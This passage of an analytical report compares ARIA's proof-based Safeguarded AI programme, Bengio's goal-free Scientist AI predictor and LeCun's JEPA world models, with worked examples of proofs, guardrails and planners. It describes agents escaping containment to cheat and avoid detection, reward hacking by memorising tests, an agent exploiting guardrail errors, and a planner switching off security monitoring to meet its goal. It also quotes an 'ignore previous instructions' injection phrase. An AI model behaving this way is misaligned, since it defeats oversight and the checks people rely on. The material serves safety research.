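The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, set out the general approach with 16 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who also proposes a predictor without goals of its own. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), argues that testing can reveal dangers but can't rule them out. For example, ChatGPT was tested for months, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

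They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** says, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. It may check a proof, or it may put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

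Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from level 0, which gives none, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for a person to read. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) also accepts level 7, at which an estimate of the risk is certain to become correct only if the computer can run forever.

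*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking. People can therefore rely on a proof from an AI they don't trust, without understanding the AI or the proof. They still have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model.

### A proof for a power grid

Dalrymple's thesis gives balancing electricity grids as a possible early demonstration. A much simplified version, with invented figures for the disturbances, shows how a proof might work. Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and a large deviation can cause blackouts. Suppose an AI controls a bank of batteries that can push the frequency back towards 50 hertz.

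Let *x* be the deviation in hertz, *u* the AI's correction and *w* the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The world model says that one second later the deviation will be

*x* − *u* + *w*, where *w* lies between −0.05 and +0.05.

The specification says that the deviation must never exceed 0.5 hertz in either direction. The proof has two steps:

1. Whenever the deviation is 0.2 or less, the AI's correction removes between half of it and all of it, which leaves at most 0.1.
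2. The disturbance adds at most 0.05, so the next deviation is at most 0.15, which is again below 0.2.

A grid that starts within 0.2 hertz of its target will therefore stay there, well inside the limit. If the controller is a neural network, the first step is the hard one, because the proof has to cover every deviation in the range, including those no tester would think to try. Real grids also have thousands of interacting parts. Dalrymple wanted powerful AI to search for the proofs and a simple program to check them.

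The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong, for instance because a large power station shuts down and causes a disturbance of 0.4. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps gives a safe outcome with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each second, this lower bound falls to about 92% over a day. The plan therefore included a monitor to compare the model with actual events, and a backup controller that would perform less well but be safe in more situations. On this grid, the backup might disconnect some customers to prevent a general blackout.

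The example allows for any demand within certain limits, rather than predicting when people will switch on their kettles. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because a model of people that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible. This works for a grid, but it is much harder to see how it would work for a chatbot. They admit that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since whether advice is harmful depends on many kinds of facts about the world.

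Some critics think the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated, catastrophic plan must be able to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the accurate model might exist only inside an opaque neural network, where nobody could audit it.

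### A new way to deploy language models

Dalrymple planned to put a "gatekeeper" around language models rather than build a rival to them. ARIA (2024) described the gatekeeper as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular task. Developers would make its parts from frontier models, adapting one copy to help experts write the world model and the specification, another to search for proofs, and another to become the controller. ARIA could leave the models opaque because only the results needed a proof, whereas Conjecture wanted AI to reason in steps that people could follow.

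ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April, describes an arrangement in which the most advanced model is too dangerous to release but can work on problems inside a secure "box". In a further call that June, ARIA compared the arrangement to a production facility, where the powerful AI would stay inside and narrower systems with safety guarantees would come out.

The programme therefore aimed to replace the way people deploy AI more than the way they build it. At present, a developer trains a general model and sells access to it, and customers connect it to whatever they like. Under Dalrymple's plan, developers would keep training such models but use the most powerful ones only behind gatekeepers. He hoped to achieve this through agreement among governments and companies, since a gatekeeper was unlikely to outcompete unrestricted access in every market.

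Dalrymple's thesis uses a simplified game-theory model to illustrate what he thought an agreement would require. The model assumes that people currently expect the safer path to take 30 years of research and to earn only 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI along the way. He argued that cooperation would become a rational choice if they expected less than about 15 years and more than about 5%, and he hoped a successful programme would change their expectations to 13 years and 6%. These figures are assumptions, and even under the hopeful ones, everyone would give up most of the profit for more than a decade.

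Proofs could at least make such an agreement easier to enforce. Each side could check the other's certificates without trusting whoever produced them, much as states use inspections to verify compliance with nuclear treaties.

### Why ARIA cancelled the secret part

ARIA divided the work into three parts. Researchers would develop the languages, databases and proof checkers in public, a single organisation would do the machine learning in secret, and other teams would build applications for fields such as energy and transport. Dalrymple explained that the machine learning, if it succeeded, "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce the risk of accidents. A method for making AI reliably obey any specification would also work for a specification written by a criminal.

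ARIA set aside £18 million for this secret work. The money was to go to a British non-profit with strong protection against leaks, including leaks of algorithmic ideas. Companies and universities couldn't host the work directly, but they could help create a separate non-profit to host it. ARIA paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals, which were due in October 2025.

ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that many of the abilities he wanted to fund were likely "to come online soon by default", and that he would probably not choose any of the teams.

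ARIA decided to spend more on the toolkit instead. It had designed the toolkit mainly for controlling physical systems, and now extended it to software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple said ARIA would release the toolkit as open source so that frontier laboratories could "use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities". Developers need difficult new tasks for training their models, and he thought verifying firewalls or cryptographic protocols would be good ones.

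Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now wants to make society more resilient, above all by using AI to produce software and infrastructure with proofs of their security. Such systems could protect a water company even from AI without a gatekeeper.

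The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but says rapid progress has disproved this hypothesis. It dropped the next round of projects on grids and other physical systems to focus on cybersecurity. In September 2026 ARIA opened a call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break the software. There is a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

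The decision to cancel makes sense if Dalrymple was right that companies will soon develop these abilities anyway, because public money spent on them would then have little counterfactual effect. Byrnes uses similar reasoning when he leaves the brain's learning algorithm to others. But the programme has also moved away from replacing frontier AI. ARIA no longer expects an agreement to confine frontier AI in time, and it is offering its developers something to train on.

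### How a proof checker trains a language model

Language model developers already use automatic rewards, such as tests that run a model's code. A proof checker can supply a stricter one. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe how this works with Lean, a popular program for writing and checking proofs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which turns what remains to be proved into something simpler. Training goes as follows:

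1. Researchers give the model a theorem written in Lean's language.
2. The model writes a group of attempted proofs.
3. Lean checks each attempt, which scores 1 if the proof is complete and correct, and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
5. It adjusts the model's connections so that attempts with positive results become more likely and those with negative results less likely.

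If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them, which is a serious problem for difficult theorems.

Kim and Yun reduce this problem by also using Lean's report on each tactic. In a failed proof, they give one score to the valid tactics before the first error and another to the faulty tactic and everything after it. The training program can then distinguish a good start from a bad one even when no attempt succeeds. They count everything after the first error as wrong because it builds on an invalid step.

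Kim and Yun's method produced modest gains. They applied it to STP-Lean, an existing model with seven billion parameters, and allowed the model 64 attempts at each problem. On MiniF2F, a set of problems mostly from school mathematics competitions, its success rate rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. On the harder university-level problems of ProofNet, it stayed at about 19%. A second model improved by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points across the two tests.

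Larger systems had already achieved much more using Lean's checks of whole proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard. In 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved about 89% of the MiniF2F test problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each.

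A proof is harder to fake than a test result. If a model is asked to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and its reward depends on ten test lists, it could write a program that stores the ten right answers. That program would fail if the reward instead required a proof that it sorts every possible list. Dalrymple makes the same point about the toolkit, in which a small trusted checker would reward a model only for proving that its code is correct in all cases.

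The model can still exploit a bad specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The researchers also have to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. They have to check the proof for gaps too, because Lean lets users mark a step as unproved or add their own assumptions. Ammann therefore expects people to spend their time auditing specifications and assumptions, while AI does more and more of the proving. A proof checker can't provide a reward for tasks that nobody can specify formally, such as comforting a friend.

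### Do both sides gain?

Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win" because if laboratories train their next models with ARIA's tools, those models will be better at proving things, and the tools will be more useful to everyone when the models come out. A utility could then verify software that human experts would have needed years to check. Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of the work of verification only has to be done once. After researchers have worked out good specifications and methods, each new system should be easier to check, so developers will have less reason to skip verification.

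A laboratory that uses a proof checker as a reward may get a language model that is better at long, exact reasoning, and that ability can spread to every use of the model. The laboratory doesn't have to write a world model, specify what counts as harm or add a gatekeeper, so the ability is very easy to separate from the safety framework. Attackers could benefit too, because an attempt to prove a program secure often fails at the point where the program is vulnerable. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that technical solutions aren't enough unless people implement them globally, and ARIA now doubts that agreement on gatekeepers will come in time.

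The harm the toolkit could do depends on what laboratories would have done without it. Lean is free, and DeepMind was using it to train AlphaProof before ARIA had built anything comparable. ARIA's tools may therefore speed up formal reasoning only slightly. But in that case they will also add little to the models' skill, and Dalrymple says that skill makes the tools more valuable.

Supporters of the programme can reasonably reply that models trained with these particular tools should be better at using them, even if their general ability would have been much the same anyway. That would help an engineer verify a firewall, but an attacker would gain little from a model's fluency in ARIA's specification language. The programme could strengthen this advantage by giving laboratories more exercises in writing and auditing specifications and fewer that only reward longer proofs.

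Verified software also favours defenders in the long run. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas an attacker who finds one flaw can use it only until somebody repairs it. Attackers have still broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. A bigger difficulty is that attackers can use a more capable model on the day it comes out, while the owners of power grids and water systems may take years to replace old software.

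Resilience against hacking also offers less protection than a gatekeeper would have. It makes some targets harder to attack, but it doesn't limit what an AI may do elsewhere, such as manipulating people. Ammann acknowledges that the new plan still depends on the reliability and alignment of the AI agents doing the work, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

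Regulators could make part of the framework compulsory. Aircraft and nuclear plants already have to meet strict safety standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to carry a similar burden of proof. If verification were cheap, a regulator could more easily require a proof from anyone who wanted an AI to control a power station, without banning AI from the industry. Such a rule would not cover most uses of a general-purpose model. To cover those, governments would need something close to the broad agreement that ARIA no longer counts on.

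## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals that could be made into an agent

The gatekeeper that ARIA first wanted would have needed a mathematical definition of harm. Yoshua Bengio, who helped set out the approach behind it, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that such a definition is essentially impossible for matters involving people and society. His proposal, Scientist AI, lets designers describe harm in ordinary language, and a predictor then estimates how likely an action is to cause it. The predictor has no goals, so it should have no reason to lie.

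Bengio is a computer scientist in Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He and 12 colleagues published the proposal in early 2025, and that June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. At first he presented the predictor mainly as an alternative to agents. He now argues that developers could extend it into a highly capable agent, which would make it a more serious rival to language models and more useful to the people who build them.

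### Learning what is true from what people say

Bengio thinks language models pick up unwanted goals from both main stages of training. They learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, by predicting human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for the effects of their outputs, such as pleasing a user, which teaches them to steer people. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio points to recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

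LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, which are the things a system is able to do in the world. The design limits goals and affordances while increasing intelligence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains how the training differs from a language model's:

1. Software labels every record in the training data. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that somebody said something, with details such as who and when.
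2. The predictor learns to explain these records. If somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, one possible explanation is that it is flat, and a better one is that the writer holds a false belief.
3. Users ask about the world in the form reserved for facts. They get the probability that a statement is true, rather than the words a person would be likely to say next.

The ideal answer is a Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by combining initial beliefs with all the evidence. Suppose one new drug in five works, and a company would announce success 95% of the time if its drug worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. An announcement raises the probability that the drug works from 20% to only about 23%, but a system trained to imitate such announcements would learn to sound confident.

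### No reward for what a prediction causes

An accurate predictor could still be dangerous if training rewarded it for being right about the future, because the predictor might make the future easier to predict. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. Scientist AI's training must therefore be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor can still forecast those effects, but it learns only from a fixed set of past data.

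Some forecasts affect their own accuracy. If voters trust the system enough to follow it, either of two opposite election forecasts could come true once released. The predictor therefore estimates what would happen if a particular forecast were released, and a separate program decides what to release, using rules that people can inspect.

The same program contains the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is with the answer and without it. It compares the two as

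logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a chosen threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the recipe's chance of working at 55%, and the chance that this answer will lead to harm at 30%. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7. A cautious threshold of 0.1 would allow the risk to rise only from 1% to 1.1%, so the user gets no answer.

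LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio thinks existing monitors are either too simple to catch a clever agent or are themselves language models that might deceive people.

### What the safety case claims

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. Their main result is

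P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments per user. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

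The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though. A predictor that hadn't learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmful might get all 10,000 wrong for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors tend to occur together.

Even if dangerous predictors are rare among untrained networks, that proves little by itself, because networks that can translate French are also extremely rare among them and training finds those easily. The argument therefore depends on *C* being small. Bengio and colleagues reason that training has no signal pointing towards harm and could find a dangerous predictor only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C*, and nobody can compute *C* or *R* in practice. Experiments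 could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't show that *R* is small.

The argument needs several other things to be true:

- **The data must be suitable.** Nobody may have chosen it to steer the predictor's answers, and the labelling must be reliable. The paper sets requirements for the labelling software but doesn't supply a finished version.
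- **The predictor must understand factual questions about people.** Nearly all the evidence in psychology or politics consists of things people have said, so the predictor has to carry over what it learned about facts from mathematics, computing and science.
- **Honest answers must be safe enough.** Many answers that each carry an acceptable risk could still add up to a serious one.

The safety case doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several predictors. It also doesn't cover attacks through hostile questions, though the predictor is expected to resist these somewhat because it would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote, not as an order. Nor does it cover agents built on the predictor, which are what most customers want.

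### How to turn a predictor into an agent

A short program is enough to turn a predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to lead to the goal, carries out the most promising one, records the result and repeats.

For example, suppose a company's website has failed and its owner wants it back within an hour. The predictor gives these invented estimates:

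| Action | Chance that the site is back within an hour | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 40% | 0.1% |
| Restore last night's backup | 70% | 0.5% |
| Switch off the security monitoring that is slowing the server | 90% | 15% |

A program that queries the predictor only about the goal will switch off the monitoring, while one that also rejects any action with more than a 1% chance of harm will restore the backup. If the restore fails, the program adds the failure to the record and queries the predictor again. The predictor might now give a restart only a 20% chance of success and a move to a spare server 65%, so the program tries the move.

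In symbols, if *h* is the record so far and *G* is the goal, the program picks the action *a* that maximises P(*G* | *h*, do(*a*)), where "do" means the program carries out the action rather than observing it. The guardrail also requires P(harm | *h*, do(*a*)) to stay below a limit.

The program can plan far ahead without many more queries to the predictor. Ten choices at each of ten steps make ten billion possible sequences, but the program can instead query the probability of *eventual* success after each possible next action. That takes ten queries a step, or 100 in total. The predictor's estimates then have to account for the program's later choices, so improving the predictor automatically improves the planning.

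The predictor has no goals at any stage, but the program without a guardrail still disables the monitoring because the predictor has correctly estimated that this would help achieve the program's goal. Using a predictor without hidden goals therefore doesn't prevent the agent built around it from pursuing a goal dangerously. This design lets people inspect the goal, but it also makes it easy for someone to delete the question about harm.

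### What a safe agent would require

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the worry that the predictor is too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio replied that he wants to turn it into one. He plans to train a single network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and says that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety can be extended to this agent.

The main difficulty is that an agent searching for the best action also searches for the guardrail's mistakes. If it considers 500 harmful actions and the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of them, about five get through. If those five are also the most effective ways to reach the goal, the agent will choose one. Bengio says a separately trained agent could learn to exploit such errors. Developers who control both the agent and the guardrail could train the agent to avoid actions whose harm the guardrail can't estimate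 reliably. The system would also estimate its own uncertainty, though he says the proof doesn't formally depend on this.

For that to work, the harm estimates must be accurate for both ordinary actions and the unusual ones a capable agent would find. Training must also avoid reintroducing rewards for real-world outcomes. Bengio would have the agent learn from records of what any agent did and what followed, instead of by trial and error. But developers would want to keep whichever version performed best for customers, and the safety case depends on their not choosing versions that way.

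Long tasks also need a stricter limit on the risk of each action, because small risks add up. To keep the total risk from 100 actions near 1%, the risk of each action would have to stay near 0.01%. An agent also needs something safe to do when the guardrail blocks an action. A predictor can usually just not answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could do harm.

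The July 2026 safety case leaves all this to future work. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions as current research. Bengio expects the agent to take longer than the guardrail, perhaps years, and to need about as much computing power as the leading models. His claim that the agent would keep the predictor's guarantees is therefore much less well supported than the claim about the predictor itself.

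### What a frontier developer could take

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be *more* capable than a language model trained with the same data and computing power, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causes that still apply when circumstances change. He offers this as a reason for companies to adopt it, and if he is right, they will have good reason to adopt parts of it too:

- **Better calibration.** A developer could train an existing model on the relabelled data so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. Customers would trust it with more work.
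- **A truthful reward model.** The predictor could score a language model's answers on subjects where no program can check them. This would be reinforcement learning, which Bengio once called "evil" on a slide, and the model could learn to exploit the predictor's errors as it does those of an ordinary reward model.
- **Faster research.** LawZero expects the predictor to suggest hypotheses and help scientists make discoveries. It could also pick experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that would settle the question is worth one bit of information, and one that would come out the same either way is worth nothing. That would help people who want to build more powerful AI as much as it would help doctors.

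A developer might even be able to turn the predictor back into a language model. Bengio and colleagues point out that one can ask the predictor how likely each possible next word in a text is, and these probabilities are what a language model produces. They mention this to show that the new training needn't lose any ability, but it also means that a good predictor could still be used to imitate people.

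Separability is therefore high for most of the method. Consequence invariance is a rule for developers to follow during training, and nothing in the finished network stops them from breaking it in the next round. Anyone running the system can change the guardrail's threshold. Honesty is harder to separate from accuracy because both come from the same training target. A company that adopted the whole predictor as an independent monitor would gain some safety, but it could also release agents that it would otherwise have thought too risky.

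### Building on existing language models

The predictor in the safety case is trained from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. Training from scratch at the frontier would cost billions of dollars, so LawZero plans two cheaper kinds of experiment. In one, it will train models with fewer than about ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it will continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI method, to see whether the model becomes more honest without losing capability.

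The second kind gives up the mathematical guarantee, though Bengio thinks the result will probably be fine. It may also be hard to evaluate, because a drop in benchmark scores might have little to do with the new method. Bengio says most of the openly available models LawZero tested did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests.

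LawZero could produce an early guardrail quickly this way. But a guardrail made from a language model might keep some of the drives that Bengio worries about, and it would be a less independent check on other language models than a guardrail trained from scratch.

### Who would control it

LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, Canada and Germany later committed 300 million Canadian dollars to pay for more researchers and dedicated computing power in Canada. LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that market and government pressures can't compromise its work, but it now depends heavily on government money.

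It has published its theory, and Bengio said in April that it planned to release the software that relabels data. Publication suits his strategy, which is to demonstrate the method on a small scale and then persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-sized version. He would also like a coalition of countries, at first democratic ones, to control the most advanced AI under a treaty that commits them to develop it safely, share the benefits and not use it to dominate others.

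These two plans don't fit together easily, because a company could use the published method without joining any treaty. Bengio also likes the idea that a coalition might "leapfrog" the leading companies with a different paradigm. If the companies kept improving their own models, the coalition's system would be a second frontier, run by governments. Bengio wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to *We're racing towards huge dangers*, a CBS News interview. But Scientist AI doesn't itself give them a reason to stop, and the coalition would need its system to be highly capable to compete.

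### Too late, too expensive or unsafe in use?

Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI advances so fast and costs so much to match. To address the timing problem, Bengio proposes releasing something useful at every stage, starting with a rough guardrail that might reduce the risk enough to allow work on better versions. This is sensible, but the early versions won't meet the conditions of the proof, so LawZero would have to show by experiment that they are better than the monitors companies already use.

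Bengio agreed that a monitor as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the cost of computing. He thinks a guardrail could cost less because it only has to predict harm. But he also warns that an agent can defeat a monitor less capable than itself, so the saving may disappear when agents become most dangerous.

Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in the method if it would give them better AI. Bengio said that they didn't really understand it, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they had. The first explanation has been weaker since July. Competition is still an obstacle, though less so for adding a monitor than for rebuilding a main model.

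Wiblin also made the case for working on existing models instead. If patching them cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would reduce the risk four times as much as a perfect replacement that removed the last 10 points. Bengio replied that the world should do both, and that it would be foolish to rely on patches alone. The comparison also depends on how well the patches work. If they cut the risk only to 40%, a perfect replacement would remove another 40 points.

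The hardest objection to answer concerns how people would use the system, because Bengio accepts much of it. Someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself, and a small group could use an obedient AI to seize power. He now thinks such a seizure is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. He replies that governments could more easily require proof of safety if a competitive, safe system existed. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more modest role, in which the predictor would warn of risks while independent checks and operational controls limited what other systems could do. That might make language models safer, but it wouldn't replace them.

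## World models: controllable planners, or new parts for language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, also wants to build AI around a predictor. His design has included a planner from the beginning because he wants machines that can accomplish tasks in the physical world, whereas Bengio started with a predictor that has no goals and only later planned to make it act. LeCun says his machines would be easier to control than language models. So far, the people who combine his ideas with language models, including LeCun himself, have used the predictor without the controls.

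LeCun's main complaint about language models is their limited ability. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them useful but incapable of reaching real intelligence. In November 2025, he announced that he was leaving Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI, aims to build systems that understand the world, remember, reason, plan, and "are controllable and safe", according to a company statement in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Safety is one of the programme's selling points, but LeCun would pursue the programme anyway.

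### Predicting the gist

A language model predicts words, and many video generators predict pixels. LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that nobody can predict or needs to predict. For example, a camera beside a windy road records thousands of moving leaves and one approaching car. A system can predict roughly where the car will be in two seconds, but no system can predict where each leaf will be.

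In 2022 LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the missing data. The summary is a list of numbers known as an embedding or representation. *JEPA for AI-Native 6G* (2026), which applies the method to wireless networks, describes three parts:

1. An online encoder turns the data that the system can see, such as the start of a video, into a representation.
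2. A target encoder does the same with the data to be predicted, such as the next few seconds.
3. A predictor tries to get from the first representation to the second.

If *x* is the visible part and *y* the hidden part, training reduces the distance

‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*)‖

where *E* and *E*′ are the two encoders and *P* is the predictor. There is an easy way to cheat. If both encoders produced the same numbers for everything, the distance would be zero and the system would have learned nothing. One common defence is to adjust only the online encoder and the predictor directly. The target encoder follows slowly, as a running average of the online encoder's past settings.

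This training involves no goals and no safety rules. *JEPA for AI-Native 6G* notes that JEPA is separate from the module that makes decisions. People also can't read a JEPA's representations, so the world model it learns is very different from the mathematical ones that ARIA wanted experts to write and audit.

### Choosing the cheapest plan

To make the system act, LeCun adds a planner and a cost, a number that is low when things go well. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) calls the result objective-driven AI and describes reasoning and planning as "energy minimization", where energy is another name for the cost. The predictor now also takes actions as input. If *s*ₜ is the present state and *a*ₜ an action, it estimates the next state as *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The planner tries out sequences of actions in this way and looks for the one that minimises

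task cost + λ × guardrail cost

The task cost measures how far the plan falls short of what the user wants. The guardrail cost measures predicted violations of rules the designers built in, and λ sets how much those violations count.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a kitchen. Its task cost is the number of seconds it takes, its guardrail cost is the chance of hitting somebody, and λ, the weight on the guardrail cost, is 100. A direct route takes four seconds with a 10% chance of a collision, so its total cost is 4 + 10 = 14. A detour takes seven seconds with a 1% chance, so its total is 7 + 1 = 8, and the robot takes the detour. With λ at 10, the totals would be 5 for the direct route and 7.1 for the detour, so the robot would go direct.

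LeCun's safety claim depends on this search. A language model produces one word after another, and its developers can only train it to make bad answers less likely. In his design, the guardrails apply whenever the machine plans. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him telling Newsweek that users can give such systems goals, and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

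Engineers can inspect an explicit cost function, argue about it and change it without retraining the whole system. But a machine that can only accomplish its goals will also accomplish a badly written one, a long-standing worry in AI safety. And as the coffee robot shows, a task with enough weight in the cost function can override a guardrail that is just another term in it, unless the designers make the guardrail an absolute limit.

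### Who writes the costs?

In 2023, Steven Byrnes examined LeCun's 2022 design. The design has an "intrinsic cost" module, which learning can't alter and which works roughly like innate drives in people. A second module learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. Byrnes agreed that this might lead to AI that is steerable and even kind, but somebody would first have to solve the hard technical problem of what to put into the intrinsic cost. He said LeCun's paper discussed alignment for only a couple of sentences and made no progress on it.

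The coffee robot is an easy case because sensors can measure how fast its arm moves or how tightly its hand grips. An AI that runs a company would need guardrails against fraud and manipulation, and nobody can write a formula for those in terms of camera images or text. The designers also can't identify which numbers in the learned representation correspond to them, for the same reason that genes, in Byrnes's account of the brain, can't specify particular neurons in the cortex. They could train another network to recognise fraud from examples, but the planner might exploit that network's mistakes, just as an agent built on Bengio's predictor might exploit its guardrail's mistakes.

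One reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests that the AI should reason from scientific models, including models of psychology and ethics, rather than intuitive guesses. People and machines would also keep comparing these models and managing their disagreements. The post calls these "responses" and says they are not solutions. It adds that people have the problem too, since human planners also get attached to clever plans that everyone else thinks are terrible.

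LeCun sounds less worried in his own replies. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. That is probably true, but a planner can resist people without such a drive if its plans score better on its objective when nobody can interrupt it. LeCun has also compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe by building them and fixing what went wrong. This is a reasonable way to improve coffee robots, but it works less well if an early failure is too large to recover from.

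Even with a perfect cost function, the robot can't avoid a collision that its world model fails to predict. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed current models to be brittle. The planner may also start with less grounding in human values than a language model. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argues that language models pick up roughly normal human values from human text, a head start that systems learning from their own experience lack. He thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. He was talking mainly about reinforcement learning and brain-like AI, but a planner that learned about the world from video would also lack much of that head start.

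### From video to language models

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 with LeCun as a co-author, shows both what the planner can do and how easily others can leave it out. The researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, then used it in two ways.

In the first, they trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of moving a robot arm. A planner tried out possible movements and chose those whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. The robot could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere, succeeding in 65–80% of attempts. The system used LeCun's design but lacked most of what his safety argument relies on, because the planner's objective measured only the distance to the goal and had no term for harm.

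In the second, they connected the encoder to a language model with about eight billion parameters and trained the pair to answer questions about videos. The combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest and 76.9 on TempCompass, two tests of video understanding, the best results at the time for a system of that size. The encoder gave the language model better visual input, but the system did not use the predictor, the planner or the cost function.

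### Borrowing the training objective

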